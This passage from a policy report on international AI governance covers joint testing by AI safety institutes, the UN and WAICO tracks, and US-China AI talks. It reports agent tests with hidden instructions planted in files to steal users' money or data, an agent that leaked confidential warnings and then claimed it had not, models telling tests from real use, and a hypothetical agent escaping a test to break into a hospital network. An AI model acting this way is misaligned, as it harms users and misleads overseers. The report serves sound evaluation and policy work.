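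The exercise also had a cyber strand, in which Britain tested Mistral Large on a French benchmark and on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

### Agents

In July 2025 the institutes met in Vancouver and published a third exercise, on AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded that the American institute attended the meeting, but *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States among the participants in the tests. The testers did use the American institute's version of Cybench.

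Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's money or data. A third kind was innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

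The larger model handled 46 per cent of the tasks safely on average, and the smaller one 23 per cent. Both figures are far below those for conversation in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different. They are also hard to interpret, because a model passed if it refused a harmful request but failed if it refused an innocent one or could not complete it for technical reasons. Such technical failures happened about 30 per cent of the time in English.

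The Farsi results show that a pass can be misleading. When the user was innocent but the models encountered a hidden malicious instruction, both models did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that the models were worse at carrying out the hidden instructions in Farsi, not more careful. The team therefore expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

In the cyber strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 challenges. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's part as a contribution of technical expertise, and the contribution was real, since only three members ran these tests. The testers changed one setting at a time: the prompt, the tools, the amount of text the agent could use, or the randomness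 of its output. Most changes made little difference, and doubling the text allowance, for instance, produced almost no extra successes. More randomness made one of the two models perform worse, although Seah and colleagues name the wrong model in their closing list of lessons.

Faulty tests affected the results more than most of the settings did. The instructions for one challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems, including missing files and broken connections, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Better models might have worked around these problems. Even so, a low score is evidence that a model cannot hack only if the challenge could be solved.

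### Korea and Singapore try again

The latest published exercise, from June 2026, involved only South Korea and Singapore. The two institutes used the same scenarios and marking criteria but built their testing systems separately, to see how much the system affected the results. In an earlier round, the two countries' results had differed widely. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported in January that the best model completed 39 per cent of its runs correctly and without leaking data in Singapore's tests, but only 8 per cent in Korea's.

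The new round, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), tested three models on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks. Nobody attacked the agents, though some simulated customers were pushy. In one run, a customer asked for a refund. The agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the company's internal warnings about her, but then revealed them and reported that it had not.

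The table shows the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe.

| Model | Scenarios from | Singapore's tests | Korea's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | Singapore | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | Singapore | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| A | Korea | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | Korea | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | Korea | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce on independently built systems. That seems a little too harsh, since the results in five of the six pairs are within five points of each other. On the Korean scenarios, Singapore left out 17 runs that hit a limit before finishing. Counting those as failures brings all three pairs within two points.

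The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios. The institutes agreed closely on safety, finding 100 and 98 per cent of runs fully safe, but differed over whether the model had done the job correctly. The models had changed since January, so better methods may not fully explain the closer agreement. Matching totals can also hide differences on individual tasks. Still, this round came much closer to a shared measurement than the January round did, even though the two teams used separate software.

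### Shared guidance

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on some principles for testing, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, give margins of uncertainty and check transcripts for faults. Most of these principles follow directly from the joint exercises. The members did not agree on how much to publish when a test concerns dangerous abilities. They also left open whether a test should rest on a "risk model", an explanation of how what it measures could lead to real harm.

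By the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, members had completed their first best-practice document, written for outside organisations that test models. It covers which benchmarks to choose, which settings to keep constant, what records to keep, and how much effort to put into bringing out a model's full ability. The three teams had differed on that last point in 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document and three companion pieces by individual members. Canada's institute argued for openness, except about material such as test questions on biological weapons. France's advised testers with little money to work out first which decision their results could change. Members plan to cover agents next. All the guidance is voluntary, and none of it gets testers access to unreleased models.

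### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and the British institute provides the report's secretariat. Yoshua Bengio's team produced an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

The advisory panel, to which each participating government nominates a representative, comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. When experts disagree, Bengio's team can therefore describe the disagreement instead of negotiating a compromise. On loss of control, for example, the first edition reported that some experts thought it implausible and others likely. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

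The 2026 edition covers the risks and capabilities of general-purpose AI and how well the available safeguards work. It reports that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which directly affects the institutes' work. The institutes had seen small signs of this themselves. In the third exercise, an agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while remarking that such simulations should be used responsibly. Korea and Singapore later replaced obviously fake details, such as addresses at example.com, to make their tests more convincing.

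### How much the new names changed

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note later added to UK AISI (2024). Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to test for national security risks, study foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. In December the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name, and describes the Network's task as building the trust people need before they adopt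 AI.

The Network's new name describes its work more accurately than the old one did. Under its original name, it began with school mathematics and reading comprehension, and from the start its papers were mostly about how to test. The Network continued to work on safety after the change. The exercise of June 2026 was as much about safety as anything before it, and both of the institutes that ran it still have "safety" in their names.

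The Network's stated purpose did change from safety to measurement, and that may matter later. If its tests turn up something dangerous, it can now publish the result without comment, whereas a network for safety would have had some reason to speak up. American officials have also become more open about what they want from the Network. CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions, alongside good measurement science. That advocacy has been fairly successful so far, since the Network's first guidance builds mainly on a publication from NIST, a U.S. agency.

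## How many countries took part, and who was left out?

In 2024 most countries had no part in the main international AI initiatives outside the United Nations. By 2026 the UN had invited all 193 of its members to join one discussion, and China had founded an organisation with 38 members. But the bodies with the most members require the least of them and spend much of their time on subjects other than safety.

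### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The usual evidence that cooperation was narrow is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN formed this group of outside experts in October 2023. The group counted how many of seven initiatives from outside the UN each UN member had joined. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

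The seven initiatives were the OECD's and the G20's AI principles of 2019, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (a group that France and Canada launched), a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI. A country counted as a party if its own government had endorsed the text or, for the convention, had sat in the drafting group, but belonging to the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough.

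| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Both headline numbers depend on which initiatives the Advisory Body chose. At most seven countries could have joined all of them, because only the G7 countries could endorse a G7 statement. Europe's near-perfect score reflects the inclusion of the Council of Europe's convention. All 46 members of the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took part in drafting it, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. Each member therefore got at least one point, and together they make up 46 of the 75 countries with any points. Without the convention, Andorra and San Marino would be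 among the 118 countries with none. The one Eastern European country with no points must be Belarus, which does not belong to the Council of Europe.

The Advisory Body also left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's universally adopted recommendation on AI ethics. The 118 countries had therefore agreed to at least one text on AI, but only at the UN or within their own regions.

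The count gives every country the same weight. Slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI show that only nine of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives rank among the top 60 AI nations. China had joined two of the initiatives, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. For the safety of frontier models, its absence from the other five probably matters more than the absence of most of the 118 from all seven.

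The Advisory Body also argued that leaving countries out is unfair and eventually makes rules less effective, though it accepted that small groups are understandable while governments are still experimenting. The initiatives had paid little attention to subjects that matter to the absent countries, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in war. It added that any "red lines" would be enforceable only if the whole world accepted them.

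That last argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A limit on training frontier models would therefore need those two countries first and could work without most others for some years. A ban on misusing open-weight models would need nearly every country, because anyone can download the models.

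### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. That October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, including testing for risks before and after release, publishing a model's capabilities and limits, and sharing information about incidents. The governments promised little beyond encouraging companies to follow it.

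In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting scheme for the code. Participating companies answer a standard set of questions about their conduct, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anyone can now compare what developers say they do, which was not possible in 2023, but the answers are still self-reported.

The G7 updated the scheme in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. At their summit in Évian a month later, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations and invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to lunch, but the leaders' texts from the summit did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

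Countries outside the G7 may declare their support for the process. The Advisory Body doubted that such openness would widen representation quickly enough. Countries that sign up later have also had no say in the wording.

### The first treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's convention is the only text from these years written to bind states in law on how they treat AI. Governments adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature in September. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and that countries outside Europe may join. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks and give people a way to complain when AI has violated their rights.

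The convention exempts much of what the summits discussed. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development are exempt until a system is ready for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention therefore mostly does not apply to a company that trains a dangerous model but does not release it.

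Parties must apply the convention in full to public authorities, but for private companies they may take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the full obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed the EU and 20 states as signatories of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Fifteen of the states are European countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Australia, Mexico, Argentina, Peru and Costa Rica helped draft the text but have not signed it. China did not help draft the convention and has not signed it.

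The first AI treaty does not yet bind anyone, more than two years after governments adopted it. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It will come into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states such as Norway or Switzerland.

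Even the EU's ratification may change little at first. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act, and it has since postponed that law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The treaty scores low on depth so far because its only ratifying party is relying on a law it had already passed.

### How the UN track grew

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on capacity-building, which in UN language means helping poorer countries gain skills, equipment and institutions. Each government supported the other's text. Both resolutions deal with civilian AI, and neither is legally binding.

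That September, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad non-binding agreement on digital technology, three days after the Advisory Body published its report. They accepted the report's proposals for an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance almost as written. The Advisory Body had also proposed a global fund, and estimated that poorer countries needed between $350 million and $1 billion a year to build their AI capacity. The Compact instead asks the Secretary-General to develop "voluntary financing options".

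The United States had turned against this work by the time the UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* contrasts his description of existential risk as an "ideological fixation" with the concern that other governments kept expressing.

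The scientific panel draws its members from all five UN regions. Its chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, presented preliminary findings in July 2026. They made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members with companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries that have it and those that do not, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke mainly about adoption and growth.

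At the session, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would submit to independent oversight and test any AI system that children can use. He also asked that developing countries be guaranteed access to AI and that data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, Johnson reported in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. More than 20 countries had backed Guterres's plan for a capacity-building network.

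The organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before Geneva. Most kinds of contributor ranked safety first, and only governments ranked capacity-building first. This weakens the case that wider membership will strengthen cooperation on safety. Most of the governments that joined late have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have good reason to ask for access to the technology before limits on it.

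Tanner and colleagues brought experts together after Geneva. Some thought that governments of poorer countries had gained their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue also has a weak mandate. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more, in New York in May 2027.

### Frontier AI at the Security Council

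The Security Council has only 15 members, but unlike the General Assembly it can make decisions that bind every UN member. It first met to discuss AI in July 2023, when China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).

On 23 September 2026, France called the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI was a matter of international security because it was giving more people expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses the meeting in the context of that summer's incidents. On the same day as the meeting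 was called, the Australian prime minister disclosed the break-in at his government's health portal.

Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their proposals. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments to warn one another of threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

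The permanent members were further apart. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, summarises their positions. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. Britain stressed transparency from companies and preparation for accidents, and China asked for equal weight on development and security. Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

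Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a binding decision on frontier AI looks unlikely for now. But interest in the subject is no longer limited to a few countries. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements in that year's General Assembly debate, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international body for AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign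 agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to another Xinhua report in Chinese, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

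WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty, which makes it more formal than the Network of AI safety institutes. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Although safety is one of these aims, Chinese officials talk mostly about other things. In November the foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and on building their capacity.

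A week after the first signing, some of the experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues held called WAICO an exercise in optics without clear commitments. That was fair enough at the time, since an organisation that is still being set up has no record to judge. They also said that it had few African participants, which is hard to accept because ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania soon raised the number to 13. By comparison, the Network has one African member, Kenya.

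### Wider inclusion or rival blocs

The table compares the groupings by who belongs and what they ask.

| Grouping | Members | United States | China | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | G7 | Yes | No | Encourage companies to follow a voluntary code |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU ratified | Signed | No | Protect human rights when AI is used, once in force |
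| The Network | 9 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Test models together, voluntarily |
| UN Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Yes, at working level | Yes | Attend and talk |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | No | Yes | Cooperate, mainly on capacity-building |

Chinese officials present WAICO as a step towards inclusion. In Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called AI a "litmus test" for the global governance system and invited more countries to join. WAICO's membership gives this claim some support. Cuba, Laos, Sudan, Togo and Dominica took part in none of the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body counted, but are now founding members. Guterres attended the signing, which lent the organisation some of the UN's standing.

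WAICO's membership can also be seen as one side of a global divide. No Western country has joined, and none of the 19 members named in reports of the signings belongs to the Network. Meanwhile, the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, and the initiative had 24 signatories by June 2026. Several experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make governments think of AI governance as a contest between two camps.

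So far the camps overlap too much to count as blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. Brazil and Indonesia endorsed the Bletchley Declaration before they helped to found WAICO, and Brazil was also a guest at the G7 summit in Évian. These governments seem to join any initiative that offers them a benefit, and neither the United States nor China has made them choose between the two camps.

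The division is sharper in technical work on safety. China does not belong to the Network. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched its own initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. Some of the experts also expected the United States and China to split over standards for AI agents. The Network's institutes had to compare their code and settings. If Chinese and Western testers never do the same, their governments could disagree about whether a model is dangerous and have no way to find out who is right.

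## How far have the United States and China cooperated?

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI at least twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026. Their leaders have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should be able to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither country has promised to limit the AI it builds, although any worldwide limit on frontier models would have to start with these two.

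### The Geneva talks

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology policy officials, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

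American technology officials were talking mainly to Chinese diplomats who handled relations with America, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

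Accounts differ even on the subject of the meeting. Brookings says that it focused on military uses of AI, whereas the White House described it as a discussion of "risk and safety" and listed no defence officials on either side. A year later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the official talks modest.

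No second round followed. It is unclear why the Biden administration did not hold one in its remaining eight months. The change of president then ended the channel, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it, according to Asia Society. The new administration also had little interest. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that *The Times* quoted someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found its approach "far more laissez-faire".

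### The statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The commitment required very little of either government. Neither had announced any plan to let a computer launch a nuclear weapon, and the United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022. The commitment was probably a bigger step for China, which discloses less about its nuclear forces. But it had almost no depth, because both countries would almost certainly have behaved the same way without it.

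The commitment also covers only the last step, the decision itself. For example, warning software might report incoming missiles with 95 per cent confidence and recommend a response when the president has only ten minutes to decide. A human would still make the decision, so the commitment would be met even if the software had in effect determined the outcome. The leaders did not address warning systems or advice of this kind, and neither country can inspect the other's command software to see how much of the process is automated.

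Still, the statement set a precedent for the two countries to name a use of AI that both reject, and a broader agreement could build on it.

### Unofficial channels

Academics and former officials kept meeting while the two governments were not talking, in what diplomats call "Track II" dialogues. Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led one on AI in national security for about seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman, a participant, said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. He said that one of its main difficulties is the political relationship between the two governments, because the participants cannot control it.

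The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In March 2024, they met in Beijing and proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

It is hard to show that these meetings influenced governments. The ministers at Seoul described some of the same dangers two months after the Beijing meeting, including models that copy themselves without permission. But they could have taken this from the research that the scientists were reading, and China did not adopt the Seoul text. The dialogues also did not lead the two governments to resume talks in the two years after Geneva. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre for international security, found that gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number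 of incidents (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* attributes the two governments' return to talks to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. The unofficial dialogues may have influenced what officials then discussed more than the decision to meet, since scholars in both countries already had lists of topics, but this is hard to prove.

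### From Beijing to Washington

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Before the trip, American officials had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side when the talks began in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problems but might produce agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The session was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according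 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and gave no details of the discussion.

Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. On 24 September Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he said China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

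The two announcements are nearly identical, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. The table shows how they differ and what each side said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Its status in September | Already established | Agreed on |
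| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control; no mention of the military |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI". The agreement may be only a courtesy to Trump. The wording could matter if anyone has to decide what the channel covers, because "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI far beyond human ability would exclude most of the incidents that worry officials, such as an agent breaking into a computer network.

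The only commitment in either text that a government could clearly break is the date of the next exchange. Both texts score zero for obligation and delegation, like those from Bletchley and Seoul. The agreement is valuable for its breadth, because it includes the two governments that matter most to frontier AI. It also gives them something to do together, which the Bletchley Declaration did not.

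China presented the dialogue as a supplement to wider cooperation. When a reporter suggested that a bilateral mechanism was closer to the American model of governance, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He said talks with the United States were useful alongside the UN and part of building a stable relationship. China had reportedly seen the Geneva talks in a similar way.

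### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

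Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

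Bessent announced a further agreement the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he gives two versions of it. The first is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that no *major* military operation should begin without a human. Some ships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version might prohibit these guns, but the second would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on.

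Either version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting contains nothing about military decisions, and nine days later neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For now, it is safest to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation.

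It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as both governments had planned. No report of a separate session had appeared by early December. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks mentioned one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. In that second case, the experts who would have to compare testing methods have not yet done so.

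### Who answers the phone?

The incident channel is meant to let each government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Some people have likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough to report, and two months of diplomacy produced no public answer.

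These details determine whether a channel works. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's network in Chengdu. The company will probably find out first. Because the channel connects governments, the company has to tell Washington before anyone can tell Beijing. OpenAI took twelve weeks to inform Australia of a similar break-in. An American official then has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing has to receive the message, believe it and pass it on to the hospital. A delay at any of these steps could lead Chinese investigators to conclude that the break-in was a deliberate attack.

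Incidents involving open-weight models are harder to report. If criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese open-weight model, its developer and the Chinese government may not know about it. A rule requiring each side to report incidents involving its own models would then produce no alert.

A government that has lost control of an AI agent may also prefer to say nothing, because a warning reveals a weakness in its companies' security. The strongest reason to warn the other side anyway is to avoid retaliation. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua argues that in a climate of deep mistrust, either power could easily mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for intentional escalation.

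### Technical exchange or arms control

Most proposals for the dialogue are modest. A Tsinghua scholar whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarises calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends narrow subjects where the risk is plainly shared:

- exchanges on how to test models for safety
- exercises in which both sides work through an imagined AI emergency, together or in parallel
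- agreement on terminology and on how to describe risks
- ways to communicate about incidents

This approach doesn't require either government to trust the other very much, because comparing test methods exposes fewer secrets than an inspection would. Both governments also have an interest in keeping dangerous skills from terrorists and criminals. The Tsinghua centre cites biology, where small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory.

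Even so, a technical exchange carries some risk, because a good test for dangerous biological knowledge shows what that knowledge looks like and how to get it out of a model. Each side will therefore hold back its most useful tests, and the two governments might end up comparing only harmless material. The Network did roughly this in its first exercise, which used school mathematics, but its members were mostly allies who could move on to harder subjects later.

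The argument for something closer to arms control is that an exchange doesn't remove each government's fear that the other will keep developing its models. If both governments ran the same test on their newest models and learned that each model could soon evade its developer's control, they would agree about the danger. But each would still have a reason to carry on, because it would fear that the other would. A mutual limit, such as a cap on the computing power that anybody may use to train a model, might remove that fear if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

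The difficulty with a cap on computing power would be checking compliance. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, so inspectors could look for them. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect training spread over many small sites, or a new method that achieves the same ability with less computing power. The cap would therefore need regular revision, and the two governments would have to trust somebody to revise it. As with tariffs in the model by Downs and colleagues, deeper cuts would also need stronger enforcement.

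The narrow agenda seems about right for accidents and for misuse by third parties. It does not address a race between the two countries, though its supporters sometimes write as if it did. But negotiating a cap would require some of the same work, because the parties would first need to agree on what they were measuring. American and Chinese officials have not publicly agreed even on a definition of a frontier model.

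### Obstacles inside each government

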